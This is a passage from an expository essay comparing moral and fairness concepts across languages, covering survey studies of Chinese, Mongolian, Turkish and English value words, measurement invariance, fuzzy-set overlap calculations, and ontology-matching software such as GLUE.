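Dranseika and colleagues argue that a translation should preserve the relations between concepts. Many Western philosophers and psychologists explain "moral" by contrasting it with "conventional", a category that includes etiquette. If "bu daode" does not contrast with "bu wenming" in this way, then it relates to neighboring concepts differently than "immoral" does, and translating it as "immoral" hides this difference.

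The researchers also pooled the top tens from all six groups, which gave 39 different acts, and calculated how much more often people mentioned each act under one word than under the other. For stealing in the United States, the difference was 66 percentage points. The median difference was 6.67 points in the United States, 8.93 in Lithuania and 1.75 in China. But comparing these medians exaggerates the contrast between countries. Because the two Chinese top tens overlapped so much, they contributed only 13 of the 39 acts. Most of the other 26 were acts that few Chinese participants mentioned under either word, so the differences for those acts in China were necessarily small. The simple count of shared acts does not have this problem.

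The groups were not well matched either. The Americans were paid online workers with an average age of 34, while the Chinese and Lithuanians were recruited through universities, and the Chinese were 24 on average. Age could affect which wrongs come to mind, but the Lithuanians, despite also being recruited through universities, gave lists more like the American ones.

### The search for a better Chinese word

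If "bu daode" is a poor match for "immoral", another Chinese word may be better. Dranseika and colleagues tried two alternatives. Chinese academics sometimes use "lunli" for ethics as a theory and "daode" for morality, so the researchers asked 52 people to list acts that are "bu lunli". These participants most often listed insulting and fighting, followed by spitting, adultery and failing in one's duty to one's parents. Only stealing and adultery were also in the American top ten for "immoral".

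The second candidate was "bu hefa", which means "unlawful". Of the 58 people who listed unlawful acts, 88 per cent mentioned stealing, 40 per cent rape and 33 per cent killing. These three acts and cheating were in the top five for both "bu hefa" and the American "immoral". Judged by typical examples alone, "bu hefa" would be the best Chinese translation of "immoral" of any term tested, but it is a poor one because an act can be illegal without being immoral, and the same list includes breaking traffic rules. The researchers rejected both candidates.

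This result shows how matching words by their best-known examples can go wrong. Murder and theft are typical of many categories, including crimes, sins and things that ruin families, because they are conspicuous acts. Cases that separate the categories, such as a harmless breach of a bad law or a cruel but legal act, would be more informative, but people rarely list them. It would also help to know what Americans list as unlawful. If that list matched "bu hefa" more closely than their list of immoral acts did, the false match would be easy to detect.

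The lists support one part of the explanation for the Beijing students' answers about killing, since Chinese speakers readily mention killing when asked about the law. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because people also apply the moral word to crimes. Stealing was by far the most commonly listed unlawful act, and 56 per cent of the Beijing students still called it "bu daode". Neither research team asked for examples of the Chinese word that can mean "evil", although killing might fit under that word.

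### Respect in Mongolia

The Mongolian term for "moral", "yos surtakhuun", is only about a century old. Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, explains that Mongolian had no such term until the Soviet period, when speakers coined one to translate the European notion, which reached them through Russian. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They combined "yos", which covers custom, rule and etiquette, with "surtakhuun", roughly "those things that have been taught". "Yos" includes how to behave as a guest, how to hold a knife and how to treat older people, among much else. Although "yos surtakhuun" was coined as an equivalent, it seems to differ in meaning from the European notion because it kept the associations of its parts.

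Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, for examples of either moral or immoral behaviour. Of the 46 who listed moral behaviour, 41 per cent mentioned respect, and no other item reached 14 per cent. Of the 49 who listed immoral behaviour, 33 per cent mentioned disrespect. Lying and being a burden to others came next, at 16 per cent each, and only two people mentioned killing. Respect was almost absent from the American and Chinese lists. Some Mongolians listed spitting and littering, but less often than the Chinese did.

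These lists are weak evidence about what the word applies to. In the earlier survey by Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, almost every Mongolian student who read about hitting condemned it. Mongolians evidently think violence is wrong, even though few of them think of it first. The new lists also had only about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire.

Coding also affects the comparison, because "disrespect" is a much broader category than "killing". Berniūnas notes that in Mongolia it can include polluting the land, and a Mongolian friend told him that lying to someone also shows disrespect. It is therefore hard to tell whether Mongolians list different acts from Americans or describe similar acts in more general terms. If a coder had grouped the American answers "killing", "rape" and "violence" under "harm", the American lists would also have a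 single dominant theme. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by asking participants for a concrete example of each item they list.

Berniūnas concludes that the term "moral" is culturally biased and unsuitable for cross-cultural research, and advises researchers not to trust dictionaries. The problem extends to non-evaluative words. *The weirdness of belief in free will* compares the English "free will" with its dictionary equivalents in four languages and concludes that the Lithuanian expression refers to the same concept, but the Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian ones do not.

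### Honour in Turkey and the United States

Two groups can agree considerably even when their lists differ, as research on honour shows. Cross, Uskul and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Prototypes and Dimensions of Honor*, asked 84 students in Istanbul and 106 students of European background in the northern United States what it means to be a person with honour. The students listed features of a person, whereas the research on immorality had collected acts. After merging similar answers, the researchers had 70 Turkish features and 75 American ones, only 16 of which were on both lists.

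Honesty was the most frequent Turkish feature, at 40 per cent. The most frequent American features, doing the right thing and being respected, reached only 15 per cent. Thirty per cent of the Turkish features described what an honourable person does not do, such as cheating, compared with 4 per cent of the American ones.

The researchers then checked whether people list the features they consider most important. They asked new participants to rate how central each feature from their own country was to honour. These ratings correlated only weakly with how often people had listed the features (0.28 in the United States and 0.21 in Turkey). Familiar phrases may come to mind easily without being central. Researchers therefore need to ask people directly how good an example is, rather than rely on how often it is mentioned.

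When 334 Turkish and 275 American students rated the combined list, their average ratings correlated at 0.62, much higher than the overlap of the original lists would suggest. The researchers also used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. In both countries they found four groups of features, which they named social status and respect, moral behaviour, self-respect, and helping others. Students in both countries rated moral behaviour as the most central of the four and social status as the least.

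Much of the apparent difference over honour seems to have come from which examples people happened to think of, but most of the difference over "immoral" remained when everyone saw the same 26 acts. The correlation between American and Chinese answers was still only 0.24.

But Cross and colleagues chose a Turkish word for honour that favoured similarity. Of the several available, they used "onur" because other researchers had judged it the closest to the northern American understanding and because, unlike many of the others, it applies equally to men and women. Another, "namus", which is closely tied to sexual conduct, was the second most common feature on the Turkish lists. A study of "namus" itself might have found a much larger difference.

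The choice of items also affected the result. In a final study, the researchers asked new participants how important each feature was to them personally, and the four groups no longer fitted the answers well. They settled on three groups, with helping others mostly absorbed into moral behaviour. To get a clear result, they dropped seven items that fell into different groups in the two countries or fitted clearly into a group in only one. This is a reasonable way to build a questionnaire for both countries, but it is partly circular as evidence that the two concepts have the same structure, because the dropped items are the ones on which the structures differed.

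Even the dimensions that both cultures shared were related differently in each. Americans who valued moral behaviour also tended to value self-respect and social status, but in Turkey moral behaviour was unrelated to either. Cross and colleagues suggest that Turkish norms are so strict that moral behaviour is expected and brings a person no extra standing. An interpreter could therefore match the parts of "honour" and "onur" fairly well and still misjudge what people infer about one part from another.

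### Students and scales

Most of these participants were students, who are a poor guide to a whole country. Reassuringly, in the third study of "bu daode", 165 Chinese people recruited online, with an average age of 30, differed significantly from the Beijing students on only two of the 26 acts. But Chinese internet users are not a random sample of the population either, and Berniūnas warns that older Mongolians and herders on the steppe may emphasise different things from students in the capital. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018) sampled more widely in *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior*. They asked more than 600 people at eight field sites, including foragers, herders and horticulturalists, what it means to be good or bad. Their question also avoids having to find an equivalent of "moral", although "good" and "bad" are much broader words.

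A larger sample does not guarantee that people understand the questions in the same way. The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised this objection in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), a critique of Clark Barrett and colleagues' study of moral judgment in ten societies. Participants on the Fijian island of Yasawa had judged all the offences in the stories equally mildly, whether or not the offender acted on purpose. Sperber thought it more plausible that they had pointed to the middle of the answer scale each time because they thought this was the proper way to respond. He doubted that notions such as "bad action" and "punishment" were similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare the answers numerically.

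Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or all of the variation, but that carefully collected data are valuable even before anyone can explain them. Sperber wanted fieldworkers to study how people in each society judge harmful acts before designing experiments to compare societies. Some Beijing students thought "bu daode" was not the best word for killing, and a modest start would be to ask them which word they would have used.

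## Is fairness an English concept?

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2006) argues in *English* that "fair" has no exact equivalent in any other language, and that speakers of most other languages have no such concept. English speakers often assume that people everywhere care about fairness, whatever they call it. In her view, they are mistaking a feature of their own language for human nature.

Some of Wierzbicka's evidence comes from her own family. She is Polish, and her daughters grew up in Australia speaking Polish and English. When they objected to something in Polish they said "to nie fair", using the English word because they knew of no Polish one, and she would answer that she did not think in such terms. Research by the psychologist Jean Piaget gives her better evidence, because it concerns acts as well as words. Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is not "juste".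 They mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, as well as cheating in games and giving one person a bigger piece of cake. His English translator mostly wrote "fair" for "juste", but an English-speaking child probably would not call breaking a plate unfair.

### A paraphrase in basic words

A linguist who explains a Polish or French word as a kind of fairness has already put an English concept into the explanation. To avoid this, Wierzbicka and her colleague Cliff Goddard write definitions using only about sixty basic meanings, which they believe every language can express. The list includes "someone", "people", "good", "bad", "do", "want", "know", "can", "because" and "not". They call this miniature language the natural semantic metalanguage. Wierzbicka bases it on the philosopher Leibniz's argument that explanations must end in something people understand without explanation. If she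 and Goddard have chosen the right meanings, a definition written with them will mean the same in every language, and native speakers can judge whether it fits how they use the original word.

Her paraphrase of "That's not fair" is roughly that someone did something bad, and the speaker expects other people who learn of it to agree because they all think alike about certain matters. They think that people who choose to do something with others know they can act in some ways but not in others, because those would be bad for the people they are dealing with. Everyone can count on nobody acting like that. This person did, so others can tell them, "You can't do things like this." The paraphrase of "That's fair" has the same background, but the speaker denies that the person did anything like that.

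Neither paraphrase mentions equal shares. Wierzbicka points out that people call the father of an only child "strict but fair", though he has no other children to treat equally. She also quotes a story in which a man wrenches a magazine from a boy, who protests that it isn't fair because he found it.

Wierzbicka's paraphrase of "just" has a different background, in which some people stand above others and can bring good or harm to those below by what they say. They ought to speak out of a wish to do good for everyone, and to make sure that people who do great harm suffer for it and that their victims get something good. "Just" can therefore describe a king or a law, while "fair" is the word for a teacher or a rule.

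These contrasts seem too sharp. Wierzbicka herself quotes an American law that called one use of motor taxes "unfair and unjust", and she takes such pairings as signs that "fair" is replacing "just". The pairings might equally show that kings are typical examples for "just" and teachers for "fair", with no strict boundary between the words.

The paraphrase of "fair" also leaves open which acts are unfair, because Wierzbicka thinks it would be impossible to list them all. Two communities could accept every line of the paraphrase and still apply their words to different acts.

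Wierzbicka tells a story about two Australian friends. Ann, an Aboriginal woman, asks Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon because her daughter has been sick and she needs food. Janet refuses, since everyone has to buy their food in the morning, but gives Ann some of her own bread. Ann thinks Janet is not being a good "sister" to her. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness. But Ann might understand that the rule is the same for everyone and still think that a sister's need matters more. In that case, she and Janet would both value fairness but weigh it differently.

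### Lacking a word and lacking a concept

In *No word for fair?* (Language Log, 2009), the linguist Mark Liberman examined a public argument about Wierzbicka's claim. The economist Bart Wilson had suggested that if "fair" is untranslatable, some cultures may lack the concept. The journalist James Surowiecki replied that English has no single word for the German "Schadenfreude", yet nobody thinks Americans take no pleasure in other people's failures.

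Wierzbicka's own method supports part of this reply. If she can state the meaning of "fair" in words that every language has, then a Polish speaker can express it in Polish, though at greater length. "Fair" is then "untranslatable" only in the sense that no single word translates it.

Wilson defended a narrower claim, that no foreign word matches "fair" one to one. The German "gerecht", for example, can also mean "just" or "equitable". Liberman found this unconvincing because "fair" has several meanings too, as in "a fair amount" and "fair to poor", which doesn't mean that English speakers confuse fairness with mediocrity. Leslie and colleagues say "fairness" has dozens of interpretations, including consistency and honesty. If hardly any words match one to one across languages, the lack of an exact match does not make "fair" special.

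Liberman's readers proposed equivalents in several languages, but the Swedish one works only in some contexts. A Swedish child who objects to something will say it isn't "rättvist", much as an English child says "That's not fair." But "rättvisa" is also the Swedish word for justice, and the philosopher John Rawls called his theory "justice as fairness". To avoid writing "justice as justice", his Swedish translator, Annika Persson, chose a word closer to "reasonableness". The German version kept the English word "fairness". As with "bu daode", the mismatch appears when speakers need to contrast the word with others close to it in meaning.

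Borrowing a word does not prove that a language had a gap. A Slovenian reader reported that children shout "To ni fer!" even though Slovenian has its own word, "pošteno", which sounds stilted in the playground. Native speakers' opinions do not settle the question either. Of two readers who discussed Russian, one called "spravedlivyj" a perfect translation of "fair", while the other said that translation teachers spend entire classes on the problem.

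Wierzbicka's history of the word is also questionable. She links the modern concept to the political philosophy of John Locke and thinks the familiar sense of "unfair" spread only in the nineteenth century. Liberman found much earlier figurative uses of "fair play". In a fable by the Scottish poet Robert Henryson, who died in 1506, a wolf asks a sheep whether it is fair play to give his master such a fright. If the idea is that old, Locke's philosophy may have made it more prominent but cannot have created it.

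The comparison between languages depends on whether the sixty basic meanings are universal. "One", "two" and "all" are on the list, but the linguist Daniel Everett has argued that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no number words and no word for "all". Wierzbicka disputes his analysis. Such disagreements are hard to settle because her rules allow a language to express a basic meaning with part of a word, a set phrase, or one sense of a word that has several. Under equally loose rules, one sense of "rättvis" might count as "fair".

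Her paraphrase also relies heavily on the word "can't". A queue-jumper is able to jump the queue, so "can't" has to mean "must not". In a language whose basic word for "can" covers only ability, the paraphrase would lose its most important part, the idea of a rule.

### Dividing a sum of money

Wilson and Surowiecki were arguing about the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining experiment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider too low. Most proposers offer much more than the minimum.

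Surowiecki took the similar results from many countries as evidence that a concern for fairness is widespread. Wilson answered that average offers range from 26 to 48 per cent of the sum in different cultural settings. But he also reported that experimenters can produce nearly the same range within the United States, from 28 to 44 per cent, by changing the procedure. Americans presumably do not acquire a new concept of fairness when the procedure changes, so a low average offer in another society is weak evidence that people there have a different concept.

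Similar offers in the ultimatum game are equally weak evidence of a shared concept. A player who offers half may believe in equal shares, fear a rejection or follow a local custom about gifts. One of Liberman's readers noted that an offer of a single dollar is procedurally fair, since the rules allow it, and that people reject it because they find the outcome unfair. Wierzbicka could answer that players bring unstated rules with them, but we can't tell from the offers alone whether they do.

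Another reader recalled an anecdote about two exchange students who each ask to use a dictionary in an exam. When an American teacher refuses a Japanese student, the class protests that it isn't fair. When a Japanese teacher refuses an American student, the class pleads that the student is "kawaiso", or pitiable. Whether or not this happened, it shows how people can ask for the same result for different reasons, since the American class appeals to what the teacher owes the student and the Japanese class to the teacher's mercy.

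Researchers could test whether language itself affects bargaining by randomly assigning bilingual players to play in one of their two languages. As of 2009, Liberman had seen no believable evidence of such an effect.

### Equal shares and earned shares

The five kinds of moral concern that Haidt and other pluralists distinguish come from moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They are fairness, care (concern about harm), loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Supporters of the theory think evolution prepared people to acquire these concerns, and that each culture develops them in its own way. In 2011, Jesse Graham and colleagues published a 30-item questionnaire that measures how strongly a person endorses each one.

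Critics objected that the theory did not separate two ideals of fairness, that everyone should receive the same and that pay should match work. In the biblical parable of the vineyard, the owner satisfies the first but violates the second by paying labourers who worked for one hour as much as those who worked all day.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, therefore replaced fairness with two foundations. They defined equality as a concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality as a concern that people be rewarded in proportion to their merit or contribution. They wrote 116 statements and narrowed them down with 3,360 participants in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each foundation. Participants rated how well each statement described them,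 from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Another 1,410 people, mostly Americans, answered both the old questionnaire and the new one, which better predicted their answers on related scales.

Equality and proportionality appear to be separate attitudes, since people's scores on the two were only weakly correlated, with an average of 0.21 across the 19 countries. The correlation was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 0.47, and indistinguishable from zero in Belgium, at -0.04. Even the positive correlations may come partly from a habit of agreeing, since agreement raises the score on every item. People who valued equality also tended to be on the political left, and people who valued proportionality on the right.

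In these results, support for equal shares varies largely independently of support for earned shares. This doesn't establish that people have two concepts of fairness, because someone with a single concept could think it fair both that everyone gets one vote and that harder workers earn more.

The statements also cover only part of what English speakers call fair. All six equality items concern money, resources or rewards, and none covers equal treatment under a rule, although the definition includes it. The item closest to Wierzbicka's meaning is about feeling good when cheaters get caught and punished. It was one of the two worst fits for the proportionality group, with a loading (a measure of how strongly an item goes with its group) of 0.29, compared with 0.72 for the strongest items. The case of the boy who lost his magazine might belong under ownership instead, which *Validation of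 the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026) mentions among the additional foundations that researchers have explored.

One of the strongest proportionality items describes how people who work hard should live "in a fair society". Translators had to find a word for "fair" in Spanish, French, Arabic, Japanese and Russian. If Wierzbicka is right, participants who read the item in different languages were answering different questions.

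### Do the questions work alike?

Psychologists look for such differences by testing measurement invariance, which means that a question works in the same way in different groups. They assume that each answer depends on an attitude that they can't observe directly:

answer = baseline + loading × attitude + error

An item's loading is how much the answer rises as the attitude gets stronger, and its baseline is the expected answer when the attitude is zero. Configural invariance requires only that the same items group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across countries. Scalar invariance requires equal baselines as well, and without it researchers cannot safely compare the countries' averages.

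Suppose an item about sharing pay equally has a loading of 0.5 in both Easton and Weston, but a baseline of 2 in Easton and 3 in Weston, where the translator chose a milder verb. A villager whose attitude has a strength of 2 will answer 3 in Easton and 4 in Weston. The average answers will then make villagers who agree appear to disagree.

The original moral foundations questionnaire had a mixed record on these tests. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, describes a study of 27 countries in which the five-foundation model failed to produce a usable solution, and another that found no invariance between Iran and the United States. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol and colleagues, 2019) found support for the five foundations in 30 societies, although the loadings differed between Western and other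 societies. Atari and colleagues criticise this study for sorting the societies into two blocks, which can hide differences within each.

For the revised questionnaire, Atari and colleagues used a more lenient test called alignment, which looks for a solution where most loadings and baselines are nearly equal across countries and only a few differ a lot. By convention, up to 25 per cent may differ. Each foundation has 114 baselines, from six items in 19 countries. Proportionality passed with 13 differing baselines and equality with 25, and neither had any differing loadings. Purity failed, with 45 differing baselines, which weakens the paper's finding that endorsement of purity rises with a country's cultural distance from the United States. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025), which re-analysed answers from 1,049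 trainee teachers in Ghana, reports that research outside the West remains scarce.

A failed test does not show that a community lacks a concept. If only the baselines differ, the cause may be a strongly worded translation or a local reluctance to choose extreme answers. If the items don't group together, people may organise the concept differently, but a bad translation or careless answers could produce the same result.

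Passing is also weaker evidence of a shared concept than it may seem, because Atari and colleagues, like the researchers who studied honour, dropped some items that had worked badly in at least one country.

The test also cannot detect a difference that affects every item equally. If all the equality statements sounded slightly more reasonable in Arabic than in Japanese, the model would treat the gap as a difference in attitude. Egypt had the highest average for equality, at 3.56, and Japan the lowest, at 2.27. But Japan also had the lowest average for four of the other five foundations, so its low scores may reflect how Japanese participants use rating scales more than what they value.

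Nobody in these surveys had to judge whether a particular act was fair, so a Belgian and an Egyptian could give identical answers about pay and still disagree about whether it was fair for the man at the baker's stall to walk to the front of the queue.

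## How can graded value concepts be written down and matched case by case?

To measure how far two communities agree on which acts are unfair, researchers have to ask both about the same list of acts, turn the answers into numbers and compare them. Fuzzy set theory provides a notation for this. Most of the comparison methods come from computer scientists, who have spent more than twenty years linking categories across separate databases.

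### Scores, shares and regions

Someone who calls a community's use of a word a "distribution" may mean a fuzzy set, the share of people who apply the word, or a region in a space of features.

A fuzzy set gives each case a membership score from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary set allows only 0 and 1. Under Zadeh's rules, the score for "unfair and cruel" is the lower of the two scores, the score for "unfair or cruel" is the higher, and the score for "not unfair" is 1 minus the score for "unfair". Unlike probabilities, membership scores need not add up to 1 across cases, so a village can count a hundred different acts as completely unfair. The theory includes rules for calculating with scores but no method for obtaining them.

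Researchers often grade how well an act fits a value concept by counting the people who say it does. If 42 per cent of students call killing "bu daode", they record 0.42 as the degree to which killing falls under the concept. But the share of people who apply a concept can differ from the degree to which it applies. For example, 1,003 is fully odd even if only 70 per cent of a class say it is.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed the third notation in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He treats a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are features that vary by degree. Colours, for example, vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and "red" covers one part of that space. The prototype lies near the centre of the region, and typicality falls with distance from it. Unlike a list of scores, a region also covers cases nobody has judged yet, because a researcher can use a new case's features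 to find where it falls in the space.

The third study by Buchtel and colleagues suggests what such a space might look like for "immoral". Across the 26 acts, the share of Americans who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average rating for harm and at 0.75 with its rating for incivility. For the Chinese participants, the correlations were 0.27 with harm and 0.83 with incivility. On a chart of harm against incivility, "immoral" would lie towards the harmful end and "bu daode" towards the uncivilised end. But the chart works only if its axes mean the same thing to both groups, and Americans and Chinese hardly agreed about which acts were uncivilised, so "uncivilised" would also need translating.

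Gärdenfors also expects the regions of natural concepts to be convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. Value words may not meet this condition. Suppose a community condemns a very harmful act done politely and a very rude act that harms nobody. Convexity implies that it should also condemn a moderately harmful and moderately rude act, but people might find it merely annoying. Researchers could test this with a series of stories that lead from one extreme to the other.

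### What a share of 70 per cent can hide

Easton's score of 0.7 for the father with the sick child could come from a hesitant village or a divided one, and a single round of yes-or-no questions can't tell these apart. A second round can. If every villager would say "unfair" on seven occasions out of ten, 42 per cent of them will give two different answers (0.7 × 0.3 for those who go from yes to no, and the same again for those who go from no to yes). If the village is split into firm camps, nobody will switch. Most real communities probably fall somewhere in between, and a formula divides up the variation:

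share × (1 − share) = disagreement between people + wavering within people

With a share of 70 per cent, the left side is 0.21. Wavering is half the proportion of villagers who switch, so if 20 per cent switch, wavering is 0.10. That leaves 0.11 for disagreement, so wavering and disagreement contribute about equally.

Hampton and Aina's results for ordinary categories show that wavering can be large. In the group that could say only yes or no, 17 per cent of the answers changed within a week, which makes wavering 0.085 on average. Since the total variation on the left side of the formula never exceeds 0.25, wavering accounted for at least a third of the variation in that group's answers. The true figure may be higher, because the formula assumes that people answer afresh each time, and those who repeat an answer they remember will look more decided than they are.

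A quicker test is to ask each villager for a number from 0 to 100. A village of hesitant people will give numbers around 70, while a split village will give many near 100 and some near 0. But people use scales differently, as the Yasawa islanders may have done when they chose the middle of the scale for every offence. Repeated yes-or-no questions avoid this problem but take longer, so a careful study might ask everyone for a number and repeat the yes-or-no question with a smaller group.

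A split may also mean that the researcher has drawn the community's boundary in the wrong place. If the older villagers all say "unfair" and the younger ones all say the opposite, a score of 0.7 describes neither group, and it would be better to map the two generations separately.

Buchtel and colleagues asked each student about each act only once, so their 42 per cent for killing could reflect hesitation by individual students, disagreement among them, or both. Any calculation that uses the figure as a membership score has the same uncertainty.

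### Matching categories by their members

In computer science, an ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations among them. Ontology alignment is the task of finding links between two ontologies. For example, a program might link "immoral" to "bu daode" with the relation "overlapping" and a confidence of 0.9. The confidence rates how likely the link is to be correct, not how much the concepts overlap, so it can be high even when they overlap only a little.

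Doan, Madhavan and colleagues (2002), in *Learning to Map between Ontologies on the Semantic Web*, built GLUE, a system that compares concepts by their members. Their opening example is a search for an academic whose American title, "associate professor", corresponds to "senior lecturer" in Australia. The two titles share no words, but comparing the people who hold them can reveal the match.

For any two concepts, GLUE estimates the proportion of all cases that belong to both, only the first, only the second, and neither. A user can then calculate whichever similarity measure suits their purpose. The researchers mostly used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of cases in both concepts by the number in at least one. It is 0 if the concepts share no cases and 1 if they contain exactly the same cases.

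Two databases are hard to match case by case because they seldom contain the same cases. Doan and colleagues used a system called GLUE to match the course catalogues of Cornell University and the University of Washington, which teach different courses. GLUE trains a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise courses in one of Cornell's categories from the words in their descriptions. It then applies the classifier to Washington's courses, which Washington has already sorted into its own categories, and counts how many belong to both the Cornell category and a given Washington category. It repeats the process in the other direction and pools the counts. Finally, it adjusts the results with general rules, such as that two categories are more likely to match if their subcategories do.

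In tests on the course catalogues and on two websites' directories of companies, GLUE found between 66 and 97 per cent of the links the researchers had made by hand. The smallest categories had only 30 to 90 examples each on average. But GLUE searches for the most similar concept, which may not be a true equivalent. The researchers could find no equivalent at Washington for Cornell's School of Hotel Administration.

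The same method could link value words if each village had kept records of its disputes. A program would learn from Easton's verdicts which acts count as unfair there, then sort Weston's cases by Easton's standard. Like McDowell's outsider, it would be trying to extend a thick concept to new cases without an insider's understanding of it. Somebody would also have to translate the villagers' disputes, which GLUE didn't require because both universities describe their courses in English. Researchers don't need a classifier if they can ask both communities to judge the same acts.

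### Killing, spitting and 24 other acts

The Jaccard coefficient extends easily to graded scores. Under Zadeh's rules, the lower of an act's two scores measures how far it falls under both concepts, and the higher measures how far it falls under at least one. This gives:

overlap = sum of the lower scores ÷ sum of the higher scores

The table applies this to two acts. The membership scores are the share of Western students who chose "immoral" for each act and the share of Beijing students who chose "bu daode".

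| Act | "Immoral" | "Bu daode" | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Spitting in the street | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.53 | 1.51 |

The overlap is 0.53 ÷ 1.51, or 0.35. A related measure, the inclusion of one concept in another, is the sum of the lower scores divided by the first concept's total. The inclusion of "immoral" in "bu daode" is 0.58 (0.53 ÷ 0.92), and that of "bu daode" in "immoral" is 0.47 (0.53 ÷ 1.12). If "immoral" were a narrower word, the first figure would be close to 1 and the second clearly lower. Neither is close to 1, so the relation is "overlapping".

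Doan and colleagues use a stricter measure than graded inclusion to find a broader concept. Their measure is 0 if even one member of the narrower concept falls outside the broader one. Graded inclusion tolerates such exceptions, which value words are bound to have.

Turning the scores into yes-or-no answers exaggerates the difference. With a cut-off at 0.5, "immoral" covers only killing, "bu daode" covers only spitting, and the overlap falls to 0.

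These two acts are an extreme choice, though. Buchtel and colleagues published the shares for all 26 acts, and repeating the calculation with other selections gives very different results.

| Acts compared | Overlap | "Immoral" inside "bu daode" | "Bu daode" inside "immoral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing and spitting | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| The 15 acts on which the groups differed significantly | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
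| All 26 acts | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| The 11 acts on which they did not | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A researcher could make the two words look equivalent by using only the 11 acts in the last row, or incompatible by using only killing and spitting. The full list suggests that "immoral" is the narrower word and that "bu daode" covers most of the same acts. But that result depends on the mix of acts, which includes littering, swearing, talking loudly and keeping one's seat on a bus. Adding more violent crimes might reverse it. The 26 acts are those that students in at least one city mentioned most often, and they are not a fair sample of everything people do wrong. GLUE's estimates rest on the assumption that its cases are such a sample.

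The cut-off also changes the overlap for the full list. At 0.5, "immoral" covers 12 acts and "bu daode" 18, with 10 in common, so the overlap is 0.50. At 0.6, the overlap drops to 0.32, mainly because stealing, hurting someone, ethnic prejudice and cheating in an exam all score between 0.53 and 0.56 in Beijing.

Even the overlap of 0.60 for the full list is only slightly above what chance would produce. When the Beijing scores are shuffled at random among the 26 acts, so that killing might receive the score for littering, the overlap still averages about 0.57. Most acts have fairly high scores in at least one group and few have scores near 0 in Beijing, so the lower scores add up to a substantial total however they are paired. By this test, Western students' use of "immoral" is almost no help in predicting which acts Beijing students will call "bu daode".

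Scores for the same word overlap far more when the two samples come from similar populations. The overlap for "immoral" is 0.87 between the Canadian and Australian students and the American adults in the third study, and the overlap for "bu daode" is 0.91 between the Beijing students and that study's mainland Chinese participants.

The Hong Kong results show why an overlap needs both kinds of comparison. Hong Kong students' scores for "bu daode" have an overlap of 0.75 with the Western scores for "immoral" and the same overlap with the Beijing scores for "bu daode". Shuffling gives an average overlap of about 0.56 in the first comparison and 0.65 in the second. The Hong Kong overlap therefore exceeds chance by more with the English word than with the same Chinese word in Beijing.

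Researchers can avoid choosing acts that favor a particular result by fixing the list before they see any scores. They could also draw the acts at random from a larger pool, such as wrongs that people in both communities recorded in diaries, and report how much the overlap varies between random lists. Adding harmless acts would not change the overlap, because an act that scores 0 for both words adds nothing to either sum.

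### Links to more than one concept

An interpreter can't tell from an overlap of 0.60 what to say instead of "bu daode" when the subject is murder. One option is to link a concept to a combination of others. In Doan and colleagues' example, one university's undergraduate and graduate courses together make up what another calls "courses". "Immoral" might similarly correspond to "bu daode or bu hefa", since Chinese speakers readily list killing as unlawful. But that combination would also include spitting and traffic offences. Adding a condition, as in "bu daode and harmful", would remove spitting but leave killing with a score of at most 0.42, because the rule for "and" cannot raise a score.

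These calculations also rely on the rules that failed for the striped apple, so researchers would do better to ask people about the combined phrase directly. Software is little help in finding such links. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative runs a yearly contest for programs that match ontologies. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one program attempted the combined links between three ontologies about organising conferences, and it got none of them right.

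Many programs instead allow each concept only one partner. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) used stable matching, which pairs concepts so that no two would both score higher with each other than with their current partners. On a test with human and mouse anatomy, this restriction raised the program's accuracy score from 0.728 to 0.832 out of 1, while changing how the program weighed different kinds of evidence made almost no difference. The restriction presumably works well there because people and mice have mostly the same organs. With value words, it would miss the cases that matter most to a translator, such as a village with two words for different kinds of unfairness.

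A set of links can also contradict itself, even if each link looks reasonable. Suppose a mapping equates "immoral" with "bu daode" and "uncultured" with "bu wenming". Suppose it also treats breaches of morality and breaches of etiquette as separate categories, as many Western philosophers do. Then no act can be both "bu daode" and "bu wenming", yet Chinese speakers list spitting under both. A program called a reasoner can detect such contradictions automatically. This one can be resolved by weakening at least one link from "same" to "overlapping" or by giving up the strict separation.

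Links can also distort a framework without contradicting it. If a mapping equates two Chinese words with "immoral", it also equates them with each other, whether or not Chinese speakers do. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues count implied relations that the original ontology did not contain as violations of conservativity. On the conference ontologies, they found 101 violations in the links from one program and only 2 in those from another.

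In these reasoners, a case either belongs to a concept or doesn't. To use one on graded value words, a researcher must first choose a cut-off for membership. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 changed the overlap between "immoral" and "bu daode" by more than a third.

### How well the software does
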